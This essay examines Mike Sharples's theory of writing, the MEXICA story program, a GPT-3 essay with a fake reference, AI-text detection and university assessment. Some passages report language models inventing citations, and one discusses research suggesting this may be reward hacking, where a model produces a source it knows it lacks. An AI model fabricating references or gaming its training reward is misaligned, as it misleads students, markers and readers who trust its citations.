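# Mike Sharples on generative AI, automated writing and education

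## Sharples's theory of writing and the idea of a story machine

Mike Sharples is emeritus professor of educational technology at the Open University in the United Kingdom. Since the late 1970s he has studied how people write and how computers can help them or write in their place. In 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, he had the program GPT-3 write a student essay and argued that universities should change their assessment in response. By then he already had a theory of human writing to compare the new programs with.

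Sharples told Leon Furze in *Interview with Mike Sharples* (2022) that he did his doctorate in the Department of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University, where he designed tools to help children develop their writing on the computers of the time. By the late 1980s he was at Sussex University, in a department where some people studied creativity in humans and others studied it in machines. He recruited a doctoral student there, Rafael Pérez y Pérez, who built a story-writing program based on Sharples's theory. Sharples set out the theory at book length in *How We Write* (1999). The two men also planned a joint book, *Story Machines* (2022), but put it off for about twenty years, until the pandemic lockdowns gave them the time. They use "story machine" to mean any device or program that generates stories.

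### How a language model generates text

The programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals are language models, which have learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next and can therefore generate new text. They work in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. If the text so far is "The knight thanked the", the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 40% for "princess", 15% for "king" and almost nothing for "of" (these numbers are invented). The software picks one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Generating a thousand-word story takes about 1,300 rounds.

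Whoever runs the model can adjust how it chooses each token by setting its "temperature". At a temperature of zero, the software always chooses the most likely token, so the same opening produces the same text. A higher temperature lets it choose less likely tokens.

Montfort and Pérez y Pérez (2023), in *Computational Models for Understanding Narrative*, compare this with a Markov chain, a simple program that computer science students write as homework. A typical Markov chain draws on one book and chooses each word from the one before it. GPT-3 drew on the equivalent of immense libraries and could use the previous 2,049 tokens, about four single-spaced pages. It could also continue a sequence of words that nobody had written before, which a Markov chain can't do. Newer models can use much more preceding text, and many generate long working notes before they answer. The notes may contain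 a plan or a criticism of a draft, but the model produces them by the same loop.

### Writing as design

Sharples's theory starts with the writer. In *An Account of Writing as Creative Design*, Sharples (1996) pointed out that anyone who knows the rules of grammar can keep producing new sentences, such as "A pink rainbow flooded into my cup of steaming coffee." That sentence is new but useless for almost anything a writer might want to do. Writers add constraints to grammar, meaning anything that narrows what may come next. Some constraints come from outside, such as an essay topic or a publisher's guidelines. Others come from the writer's memory of how a genre works or how events usually go.

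Together the constraints mark out what the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called a conceptual space, the range of ideas that fit the task. The space makes writing manageable, because the writer no longer has to search everything in memory, but it also makes writing predictable. On this account, writers are creative when they become aware of the space and deliberately change it.

Sharples illustrated this with a recording of an experienced writer thinking aloud. The man had to write a short story on "A Night at Luigi's". He started from the usual restaurant routine, in which a customer orders wine, tastes it, and sends it back if it is bad. He remarked that there was no story in that. He then negated one step, so that the customer sends the wine back even though it is good. Next he substituted Luigi, the owner, for the customer, so that Luigi tastes the wine and rejects it. This gave him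 a plot about a restaurant owner who impresses his customers by publicly turning down his own wine. These operations are trivial once somebody has named them, but Sharples thought the hard part was noticing the routine, since most of us follow it without thinking about it.

Sharples called writing "design" because it shares several difficulties with an architect's work. The problem is not fully specified, and the writer discovers much of it while trying to solve it. There is also no definite point at which the text is finished, so writers stop when time runs out or when further improvement no longer seems worth the effort. Like architects, they often base the whole work on one early idea. In an interview that Sharples quotes, Gabriel García Márquez said he couldn't make progress on *One Hundred Years of Solitude* until he found the tone, which was the way his grandmother told stories.

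The theory centers on a cycle of two phases, engagement and reflection. In engagement, the writer turns a chain of associated ideas into text, guided by constraints. This takes up all of working memory, so a writer can say the words aloud while producing them but can't think about them without stopping. In reflection, the writer stops, rereads, lets ideas form, and makes plans, which become new constraints that guide the next period of engagement. Sharples reprints a seven-year-old's story to show what engagement produces with hardly any reflection. A girl gets too much dinner money, spends some, arrives late at school, takes a toy rabbit home, and her mother sends her to bed. Each event suggests the next, but the story has no overall direction. The phases are much shorter than drafting and revising. Montfort and Pérez y Pérez describe them as kinds of thinking that alternate minute by minute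 during both.

For evidence, Sharples relied on a study by Luuk van Waes, who had forty people write two short reports each, logged their keystrokes, and used twelve measures to sort the results into five profiles, ranging from people who plan first to people who hardly pause. Sharples redescribed the profiles as different rhythms of engagement and reflection. The profiles fit this description, but perhaps too easily, since almost any pattern of typing and pausing would count as some rhythm. His claim that nobody can compose and examine a sentence at the same moment is more interesting because it would be easier to prove wrong. Sharples suggested several ways to test his account but left the tests for later. He also listed what it omitted, including motivation and writing with other people.

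### MEXICA, a program that follows the cycle

One way to test whether a theory is complete enough to work is to make a computer follow it. Pérez y Pérez did this in his 1999 doctoral thesis with MEXICA, a program that produces plots about the Mexicas, better known as the Aztecs. Pérez y Pérez and Sharples (2001) explain the program in detail in *MEXICA*.

The user first supplies a list of possible actions, each with its preconditions and consequences, and a small set of finished stories. The program builds schemas in its memory from these stories. Each schema links a situation, with the names removed, to the actions that came next. If a character in an old story felt grateful and then rewarded someone, gratitude in a new story can lead to a reward.

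As the new story unfolds, the program keeps a separate record for each character, called a story-world context. Each record holds emotional links, such as love or hatred, and tensions, such as a life in danger, a captive, or two people in love with the same person. An action changes only the records of characters who are present.

Pérez y Pérez and Sharples show why this is useful with a quarrel at a Sunday market. A farmer tries to kill the jaguar knight, so the knight hates him and beats him, and the farmer comes to hate the knight in return. At that moment the princess arrives. She missed the attempt on the knight's life, so her record contains only a knight beating a farmer for no reason. If the program continues from her record, she may punish the knight, who resents it and takes revenge. If it continues from the knight's record, he may kill the farmer and offer his heart to the gods.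 Most of the story comes from the misunderstanding, which the program produces simply by tracking which characters were present at each event.

During engagement, MEXICA looks for a schema that matches one of the current records, retrieves the actions associated with it, and picks one at random. The action changes the records, and the search begins again. When no schema matches exactly, the program accepts one with up to twice as many elements. If that fails, it drops details from the record and retries. This phase uses neither character goals nor a predetermined plot, whereas most story programs of the period relied on one or the other.

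After three actions the program switches to reflection. It switches sooner if it reaches an impasse, where no usable action turns up, and then it looks for what followed the same action in an old story. Reflection also includes these checks:

- Coherence. If the princess has cured a knight who was never hurt, the program inserts an event in which he twists his foot.
- Novelty. If the new plot comes out as a copy of an old one, the program allows only the least used actions in the next round.
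- Tension. A princess who goes to the market, buys a blanket and meets the jaguar knight has had a pleasant day, but the tension has not moved. The program then filters out quiet actions, and an enemy who bursts in and kidnaps her becomes a likely continuation.

Apart from the repairs, then, reflection adds little text of its own. It hands new constraints back to engagement, as the theory requires.

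To evaluate the program, Pérez y Pérez and Sharples put seven stories into an internet questionnaire. Fifty people from twelve countries, most with postgraduate degrees, rated the stories on a five-point scale. Four stories came from MEXICA: one from the full cycle, one from engagement alone, and a "boring" version of each, with tension held low. Two came from older programs, MINSTREL and GESTER. A person wrote the seventh, in the same stilted format as the machine stories.

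| Story | Flow | Structure | Content | Suspense | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEXICA, full cycle | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Human | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| MINSTREL | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| MEXICA, full cycle, low tension | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| MEXICA, engagement only | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| MEXICA, engagement only, low tension | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
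| GESTER | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The full cycle scored 1.2 points higher overall than engagement alone, which is the comparison that matters for the theory. Pérez y Pérez and Sharples wrote that the full-cycle story scored highest in every category, though their figures show it tied with the human story on structure and suspense. They suggested that the human writer may simply have coped badly with a contrived task, and did not conclude that MEXICA writes better than people.

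A bigger weakness of the design is that only one story represented each version of the program. With fifty readers, the study can show which of two stories people prefer, but not whether reflection or a lucky random pick made the difference. Hongisto (2026), in *Striving towards automated writing*, raises a further problem with ratings that compare human and machine stories, which is that developers shape so much of the output that the two categories blur. She finds this problem throughout more recent research. MEXICA is a clear case, because people wrote its old stories, its actions, and even the sentences it prints.

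A later version of MEXICA grades its own plots. Montfort and Pérez y Pérez reproduce one in which an eagle knight kidnaps a lady, the two wound each other, each finds a cure, and she escapes. The program's report flagged an abrupt beginning and an unconvincing line in which the knight cures himself, then gave the story 95 out of 100. Such a score shows only that the plot meets the standards somebody programmed in.

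### *Story Machines* and Freedman's objection

MEXICA is one of many examples in *Story Machines*, the book Sharples wrote with Pérez y Pérez. The book covers programs that generate fluent language, simulated worlds whose characters behave believably (storyworlds), and programs that imitate the way a human storyteller thinks. Sharples told Furze about two examples from the long history of automated writing. John Clark's clockwork machine, which went on show in 1845, could produce over 28 million different Latin verses. Scott French wrote *Just This Once*, a 1993 novel in the style of Jacqueline Susann, with an AI system he had spent eight years developing. In his review, *Story Machines by Mike Sharples and Rafael Pérez y Pérez* (2022), Furze said he had expected a book of predictions and was pleased to get a history. In *Science*, Stephanie Dick praised the book's collection of nearly a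 hundred machine-made stories.

The book's title covers very different things, and in his interview with Furze, Sharples distinguished a model of a storyteller from a model of language. He said that weather forecasters have models they can play with, but students of writing never really had one. A program like MEXICA provides one, because you can remove a part and see how the stories change, as in the questionnaire comparing stories with and without reflection. He called GPT-3 and similar systems expert wordsmiths, built to continue text and imitate style. He said they lacked any model of how the world works and couldn't examine their own writing. In terms of his theory, they carry out engagement but not reflection, the other half of the cycle.

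Montfort and Pérez y Pérez make much the same distinction. They argue that a language model's settings concern the statistics of words, while MEXICA's concern things like the pace of the plot. MEXICA's plot exists before any sentences do, so the program can print it in Spanish as easily as in English. Researchers can also switch off parts of a language model, but those parts aren't labelled "impasse" or "tension".

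In his *Book review* for ICT & Computing in Education (2022), Terry Freedman called the book detailed and enjoyable, but thought that AI reveals more about how computers emulate the creative process than about the process itself. Pérez y Pérez and Sharples had conceded much of this two decades earlier, when they described the program as a way to explore a theory of writing and "not a model of a human writer". They used words such as "reflection" and "memory" to match parts of the program to parts of the theory, not to claim that the computer thinks.

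That answer holds for one use of the program. Building MEXICA forced Pérez y Pérez to decide things that the theory had left vague. Sharples had written that a writer searches memory for ideas that fit, but a program needs an exact specification of what to search with. MEXICA uses emotional links and tensions, which is a real proposal about stories. Building a program can clarify a theory in this way without showing anything about brains. But the 2001 paper also claims that the quality of the stories shows the theory to be plausible as an account of writing, and in 2022 Sharples told Furze, with no caveat, that it was great to have "a model of the human writing process". Freedman has a point here, because a program can reach a good result by a route that no person takes.

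### What readers make of AI fiction

At the end of the 2001 paper, Pérez y Pérez and Sharples asked why story programs were so far behind people. They answered that nobody yet fully understood creativity, and that the existing theories were too complex to turn into code. Machine fiction later improved without the better theory that their answer implied it would need.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told each reader that a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely, according to the news report *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*. Readers found the AI stories more absorbing and rated them higher in quality, and they appreciated them especially when they wrongly believed a person had written them,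 as Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reported. The obstacle for AI fiction may now be readers' perception of it rather than its quality, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings*. With only three stories on each side, a different choice of human stories might have changed the result. Still, the AI stories were complete, with plots, and ordinary readers didn't seem to find anything missing.

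Expert readers are less likely than general readers to prefer AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three language models and human writers trained in creative writing master's programmes produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of fifty celebrated authors. Then 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. When the models were given only instructions and a few examples, the trained readers picked the AI passage for quality about a quarter of the time, while general readers picked it in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model.

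Next the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of thirty authors. The trained readers now had a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage for quality, and general readers a 70% chance. This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed the clichés that had put the trained readers off.

This is strong evidence about prose but weak evidence about plot, because the researchers specified the content of each passage in detail. In at least one study of whole stories, critics ranked those by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's (Marco and colleagues, 2024, cited in *The Reader is the Metric*, 2025). The models that Chakrabarty and colleagues used all date from 2024, and later ones are considerably stronger.

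So a program doesn't need an explicit model of stories or writers to produce short fiction that general readers like. A language model may well have learned regularities of plot implicitly from the stories in its training text, but reader ratings can't show whether it has. On novels, Chakrabarty and colleagues thought in 2025 that a model could not yet keep plot and theme coherent over thousands of words without human guidance, though they expected that to change.

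Montfort and Pérez y Pérez could accept all of this, since they never meant MEXICA to compete on output and value it for what it explains. But the 2001 argument that good stories are evidence for the theory behind the program is now weaker, because programs built with no theory of writing also produce good stories. Evidence for the cycle of engagement and reflection has to come instead from keystroke logs and thinking-aloud recordings of people writing, which Sharples was already using in the 1990s.

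## The machine-written essay and whether it can be detected

While looking for ways to promote *Story Machines* in 2022, Sharples realised that students could use a story generator to do their coursework. He tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3 and published the result on a London School of Economics blog in May (Sharples, 2022). *Automated Essay Writing* (Sharples, 2022), a longer journal version published that summer, explained why the program invents its evidence and why he thought detection would fail.

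### The essay on learning styles

The essay was about learning styles, the idea that each student learns best in a particular way, such as by seeing, hearing or doing. Sharples typed "The construct of 'learning styles' is problematic because", and GPT-3 continued for about 400 words. The essay argues that the construct ignores how learning styles come about, then describes visual, auditory and kinesthetic learners. It cites a 1997 review by Dunn and Dunn in which, according to the essay, students changed categories when the teaching changed. It concludes that people learn their preferences and can adapt. When the text stopped, Sharples typed "References", and GPT-3 added an entry for the 1997 paper with a volume, issue and page numbers.

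The paper GPT-3 cited doesn't exist. There is a journal called *Research in Education*, but it had no issue 7(2) in 1997. GPT-3 attributed a critique of learning styles to Dunn and Dunn, real researchers who devised a learning-styles inventory. Sharples could find no study in which they claimed that the styles are flexible.

Sharples thought that on the surface this was a mediocre to good student essay, though very short. Two plagiarism checkers each rated it over 95% original, because they look for copied text and GPT-3 had copied nothing. He then had GPT-3 assess the essay, and it praised the use of evidence from research but did not flag the fake study. He wrote that "nobody learns, nobody gains" if students generate essays and teachers use AI to mark them.

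This was one essay, although Sharples said it was his first attempt. Readers who tried the same prompt got weaker results. One wrote in the blog's comments that her early results might pass for the work of a 14-year-old, and that later ones stopped after a paragraph. Sharples replied that he had used an older version of GPT-3, built to continue text, while the latest version was built to follow instructions.

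The prompt also contained the thesis, so GPT-3 did not have to choose which side to argue. Newton (2015), in *The Learning Styles Myth is Thriving in Higher Education*, found that 89% of recent research papers on learning styles endorsed the idea, even though the evidence had discredited it. A student starting from that literature could easily have argued the wrong side.

Sharples put the price of an essay at around 1 US cent in the blog post and around 50 cents in the journal. His footnote gives OpenAI's price as 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, and *Original essays written in seconds* (Sharples and Pérez y Pérez, 2022) uses the same rate. The 400-word essay was about 530 tokens, so it cost about 3 cents. Fifty cents would have bought more than 6,000 words, twice what GPT-3 could produce in one go. His point holds at any of these prices, since essay mills charged up to £400 for a 20-page essay.

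Sharples also used GPT-3 to generate a research paper. He gave it the title of a real article in the journal he was writing for, had it produce three abstracts, and picked one. He then added headings such as "Introduction", "Discussion" and "References", and the program filled in the text. Finally, GPT-3 generated a new title from the abstract. The 2,200-word paper took under five minutes to produce. Sharples doubted that it would get past an editor, but expected a flood of papers written with AI.

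Published reference lists show signs of that. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences. An average of 0.89% of papers contained an invalid citation between 2020 and 2024, rising to 1.61% in 2025. Some of these are ordinary human errors that authors copy from each other (one faulty citation appears in 16 papers), but the increase in 2025 is harder to explain that way.

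### Language without knowledge

Sharples didn't treat the fake reference as a glitch. His explanation runs roughly like this:

1. GPT-3 is a model of language. It has no experience of the things that the language is about.
2. It therefore has "no internal inspectable model of how the world works".
3. A writer needs such a model to judge whether a text is accurate or decent.
4. So GPT-3 can't reflect on what it has written, and adding a tool that checks references would not change this.

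The weak point is the word "inspectable", because a system without an inspectable model of the world might still have one that nobody can read. MEXICA's model is easy to inspect, because a programmer can print the list of who loves or hates whom. GPT-3's knowledge, if it had any, was spread over billions of numbers. But the conclusion in step 4 depends on the stronger claim that there is no model at all. Librarians can check references even though nobody can read their world models.

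Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces text, now bears on both claims. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and its internal activity represented Texas before it did so. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with the corresponding activity for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has only language, because it used a fact about geography that the researchers could find and change. They also reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the model is at best partly "inspectable".

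The same work includes an error much like the Dunn and Dunn reference. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. By default the model declines to answer such questions, but a familiar name suppresses that default, even when the model can't recall any particular paper. GPT-3 had no such default in 2022, but it also produced a familiar name, citing Dunn and Dunn for a paper that doesn't exist.

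Tests of behavior also suggest partial knowledge. *HalluWorld* (2026) put a dozen models into small artificial worlds, such as grids and chess positions, and asked them what was there. The best models were nearly perfect on what they could directly observe, but they still made mistakes about what they had seen earlier and what an action would lead to.

Sharples's claim that the systems can't judge their own accuracy has held up better than his claim that they have no knowledge. Xu and colleagues showed 13 models a hundred references, half of them invalid, and asked which were real. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

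*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) offers a rival explanation for the invented references. Training rewards answers that look well supported, and a fake citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check. On this view, the cause is partly what companies reward, and a model could know that it has no source and still produce one. Sharples came close to this view in his January 2023 talk *Plagiarism Past, Present, Future*, when he explained that GPT-3 had invented a study "because I asked it to", since his prompt had demanded academic references and evidence. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) later found that ten models produced no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any.

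### Do newer models still invent references?

By 2024 Sharples was repeating the exercise with a fuller prompt. It asked for a 500-word essay by a Master of Education student, with references and research evidence, starting with the same words as in 2022. *Generative AI and Education* (Sharples, 2024) shows two of the results. Sharples marked one as containing an invented study and a fake paper. The other has eight references, all to works that exist.

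That is a clear improvement on 2022, but the good essay still has faults that a careful marker would catch. It cites Kolb and Gardner in the text but leaves both out of the reference list. It also calls a 2008 article by Pashler and colleagues a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), when the article is an ordinary review. Both the model and the prompt had changed since 2022, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

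Larger studies give a better idea of how often this happens. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that doesn't exist. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The test was hard because the missing reference in 50 of the passages had itself been fabricated, so there may have been no obvious paper to name.

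Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, mainly because it declined about half of the requests on the grounds that it couldn't give reliable details. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fake. Still, Sharples's argument seems to rule out such refusals, since a system that declines on those grounds is making some judgement about its own accuracy, even if inconsistently.

AI systems invent far fewer references when they can search the web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten search-enabled systems cited and found that between 3% and 13% had apparently never existed. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of searches in cardiology, found that no tool invented anything in lists of up to ten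 references. When the researchers asked for longer lists, which a student essay rarely needs, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all of them after the eleventh entry.

Search isn't a guaranteed fix. Xu and colleagues found no average benefit from switching it on, though they used an outside service that may not have given the models their full search tools. Training models to search may also make them cite more when they can't search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that models released in 2026 cite far more than those of 2025 when they work on mathematics problems offline, so users meet more fake references. The researchers suspect that the models learned to cite while they had a search tool and keep doing it without one.

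A real reference can also be attached to a false claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the cited source exists and whether it supports what the model wrote. The best system tested failed on about 30% of claims with web search and about 60% without. The paper used deliberately difficult questions in law, medicine, research and coding, so these are not rates for everyday use. A marker is least likely to notice a false claim with a real reference, because finding it means reading the source.

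In 2022 Sharples thought it unlikely that OpenAI would build tools to check for accuracy, because the company was focused on artificial general intelligence, not education. This was mostly wrong. OpenAI gave ChatGPT web search and then Deep Research, a mode that reads many pages and writes a report with citations. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), Deep Research invented none of its references, and 78% of them were correct in every detail. Even a company with no interest in education has reason to reduce fake citations, because lawyers and doctors also want fewer of them.

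Sharples was right that other people might build checkers. Rao and colleagues wrote one in 83 lines of code that tests whether a web address works and whether an archive has ever recorded it. When three models used it to correct their own answers, fewer than 1% of their links were broken. But a link can work even if the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it, and the results of Fan and colleagues are consistent with Sharples's further claim that such tools would leave the underlying limitation in place.

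### The arms race over detection

Sharples argues that an equally good generator could evade any program that recognises machine-written text, so building detectors only starts a "futile computational arms race". He and Pérez y Pérez added that a little editing by the student would make the text even harder to detect.

Sharples first tested detection by asking GPT-3 whether a person or a computer had written the learning-styles essay. Its response was that a computer seemed more likely. Then, as a joke at his own expense, he gave it the introduction to one of his own highly cited papers. The response listed signs of AI there too, including the lack of a clear authorial voice. In January 2023 he asked about a new GPT-3 essay, and the response attributed it with certainty to a human, on the grounds that a computer couldn't manage such nuance. These tests show that a general language model of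 that period was unreliable as a detector, but they are weak evidence about software built for detection.

For human readers he relied on a small test by the website EduRef, which had professors grade essays without telling them that a machine had written some. Sharples later tabulated the grades:

| Topic | Human essays | GPT-3 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | B, D | C |
| US history | B | B− |
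| Law | A−, C−, F | B− |
| Creative writing | A, B+, D+ | F |

There was only one machine essay per topic, so the grades could easily have come out differently. Sharples also cited a larger study by Uchendu and colleagues (2021), who concluded that people detect machine-written text "at chance level".

The best evidence for his view came later, when Scarfe and colleagues (2024) at the University of Reading submitted essays and answers by GPT-4 to real undergraduate assessments. In a later version of his slides, Sharples reported that markers failed to notice 94% of these submissions and graded them, on average, half a grade boundary higher than real students' work. The markers didn't know about the experiment, so it measures how much AI-written work gets through ordinary marking, which is what a university most needs to know, rather than how well markers can detect it when they are looking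 for it.

In a study by The Open University, training helped markers find more AI-written answers, but it also led them to wrongly accuse more students.

More recent work weakens the claim that people can't recognize machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people who often use language models for writing read 300 articles, and the majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one. The articles were magazine-style nonfiction, though, and a student's essay normally has one marker, not five. Even so, "chance level" describes how inexperienced readers did with older models, not a fixed limit on what people can do.

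Detection software has improved as well. Sharples noted in 2024 that OpenAI's own detector had labelled 9% of human-written text as AI, while the plagiarism company Turnitin claimed less than 1% for its own product. Jabarian and Imas (2025), two economists with no product to sell, found that the best commercial detector they tested, Pangram, made almost no false accusations on medium and long passages. Their passages included news, reviews and extracts from novels, but no coursework. However, Crockett (2025), in *Parting thoughts*, written as he retired after 30 years at the University of Northampton, called AI-text detectors increasingly unreliable and ultimately pointless.

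The arms-race argument shows that a determined person with a good enough tool can probably get past any given detector, so a clean result doesn't prove that a student wrote the essay. It doesn't show that detectors are useless, because many students who hand in machine text aren't determined, and a detector that catches careless cheating may still be worth having.

False accusations are the more serious problem, and they affect some students more than others. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, on the assumption that people choose surprising words more often than machines do. Someone writing in a second language tends to use a smaller and more common vocabulary, which can look like machine text. Sharples pointed to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors on average misclassified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers.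 Those detectors are old now, but a newer one with a low error rate on published prose could still have a high one on international students' essays.

Even a small error rate matters when most students are honest. Suppose machines wrote 200 of 1,000 essays and a detector catches 90% of those, or 180. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 800 honest essays, 8 of the 188 flagged students are innocent. If it wrongly flags 5%, 40 of 220 are innocent, or nearly one in five. The proportion rises as cheating gets rarer. If machines wrote only 50 of the 1,000 essays, the detector with the 5% error rate would flag 45 of them and about 48 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent.

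A detector's score also gives an innocent student no specific evidence to rebut. If a reference looks fake, however, the marker can search for it and ask the student to produce it. In January 2023, Sharples recommended checking references and looking for invented studies and mistakes about how the world works. This was good advice for GPT-3, but checking references catches fewer machine-written essays as search-enabled models cite more papers that exist.

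## What student assignments should test when AI can write them

Sharples thought the learning-styles essay showed that something was wrong with the assignment, as well as that students could cheat on it. In *AI now writes essays* (2022), he asked whether teachers who set work that AI can answer are really helping students learn. He believed GPT-3 understood nothing about learning styles, so a student could presumably get through the assignment without understanding much either. He wanted universities to move from summative assessment, which grades what a student has achieved, towards assessment for learning, which aims to help the student improve.

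Sharples still saw value in essays, writing in his journal article that they are easy to set, assess depth of understanding, and train students to argue. Student essays date from the early 19th century, when some European universities had students write papers to discuss in seminars.

### Is a task worthless once a machine can do it?

The argument depends on the unstated premise that a task has little learning value if a machine can do it. A calculator does long division without understanding numbers, but a child may still learn something about numbers by doing it by hand. But when Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986, they found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at pencil-and-paper work. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine and ten), where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. So whether pupils should practise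 a skill depends much more on their age and on what the skill leads to than on whether a machine has it.

The premise also has an implausible consequence. Higher Ed Dive reported that in August 2026 an AI committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT, 2026) concluded that AI can "provide reasonable responses to almost any written assignment" in the undergraduate curriculum. Those assignments include essays, proofs, code, and maths and science problems, according to The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*. If the premise were true, MIT's students would now learn little from proofs that taught earlier students a great deal.

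According to Sharples's theory of writing, writers discover much of the problem while working on it, so a student who doesn't do the writing misses some of the thinking.

In *Student assignments in a time of language modelling*, Helen Beetham asks how students are supposed to recognise good writing if they never write, or only write with AI. She was answering the head of assessment at the International Baccalaureate, who had suggested that understanding whether an essay is good will matter far more than being able to write one. Beetham says good writers are usually good critics, but criticism alone doesn't make someone a good writer.

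A narrower version of Sharples's argument still holds. Universities have used essays both to make students think and to find out whether they can. Writing an essay still makes a student think, but a marker can no longer infer much about a student from a good essay written at home.

### How universities react

In 2022 Sharples placed AI in a line of devices that students adopted before their teachers did, including pocket calculators, mobile phones and translation software. Institutions, he wrote, "ignore, resist, then belatedly accommodate". By 2024 Sharples had replaced this sequence with four options, each with a cost:

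| Response | Cost or difficulty, according to Sharples |
|---|---|
| Ban | Confident students keep using AI and challenge decisions based on detectors |
| Evade | Supervised exams are costly and limited, and it gets harder for students to state when they used AI |
| Adapt | Universities need new assessment methods, policies and guidelines |
| Embrace | Building trust takes a long time |

Asking students to declare their AI use is a problem because ordinary software now includes AI. Sharples listed steps from checking spelling and grammar to "brainstorm ideas", "rewrite my document" and generating the whole assignment, and asked where a university should draw the line. Most people would allow the first step and forbid the last, but there is no obvious place to stop in between.

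The four options describe events better than the 2022 sequence does, because universities are following several of them at once. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), written for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, reports on a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates. Just over a third said their institution encourages them to use AI, and about as many said it doesn't. The share whose institution provides AI tools rose from 9% in 2024 to 38%.

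"Evade" is the weakest category because it groups exams, where an invigilator can stop a student from using AI, with declarations, which depend on the student's honesty. That difference later became central to the debate.

### When AI marks the essay

Sharples warned that if students write with AI and teachers mark with it, "nobody learns, nobody gains." He got GPT-3 to assess an essay on learning styles by adding "Here is a short assessment of this student essay:" at the end. The review missed the essay's fake reference, so he concluded that the program had turned one text into another without understanding what the essay meant.

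Models have improved a lot since then, but they still have trouble with marking. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had already marked, using the best of 27 prompts for each model. All three gave the weakest work too many marks and the strongest too few. They also rewarded features of the language more than human markers did, roughly as Sharples had complained.

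At Cambridge, the best model's ranking of the assignments had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking, which is within the range that earlier studies found between two human markers (0.47 to 0.93). At Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, agreement was near the bottom of that range or below it. GPT did best at Cambridge and worst at Manchester Metropolitan, so one university can't rely on another's trial. Averaging the three models didn't reliably help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Newer models may do better, but a university would have to check that with its own assignments.

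Feedback can be useful even when the grade is inaccurate. In *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models* (2025), three trained graders rated AI comments on students' reflections out of five. The comments averaged 4.2 for empathy and 4.1 for factual accuracy, but 3.8 for giving students something they could act on.

Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Students who had both AI support and feedback from lecturers did best, while those who had only AI support scored lowest and were the most confident. Although diagnosis differs from essay writing, the result suggests that Sharples was right to worry about removing the teacher, but too sweeping in saying that nobody gains. Students can learn from AI comments on essays they wrote, especially if a teacher also responds, but they have little to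 learn from anyone's comments on essays they didn't write.

### Assignments a teacher could set

Sharples's main proposal for coursework is an independent research project. Each student investigates a different question and writes a report on it. The teacher comments on the report, and the student then writes a critical reflection on the comments and on the issues the project raised.

He also suggested several classroom exercises, which Sharples and Pérez y Pérez (2022), in *Transform learning with AI*, describe in more detail:

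- The teacher generates a few essays on one topic. Students criticise them and then write better versions of their own.
- The teacher sets an open question, and each student tries various prompts to get different AI answers. Small groups discuss the answers against the marking criteria. Each student then writes an essay that draws on them.
- The student writes the first paragraph of a story, the AI writes the second, and they continue in turns. The student has to respond to whatever the AI introduces.

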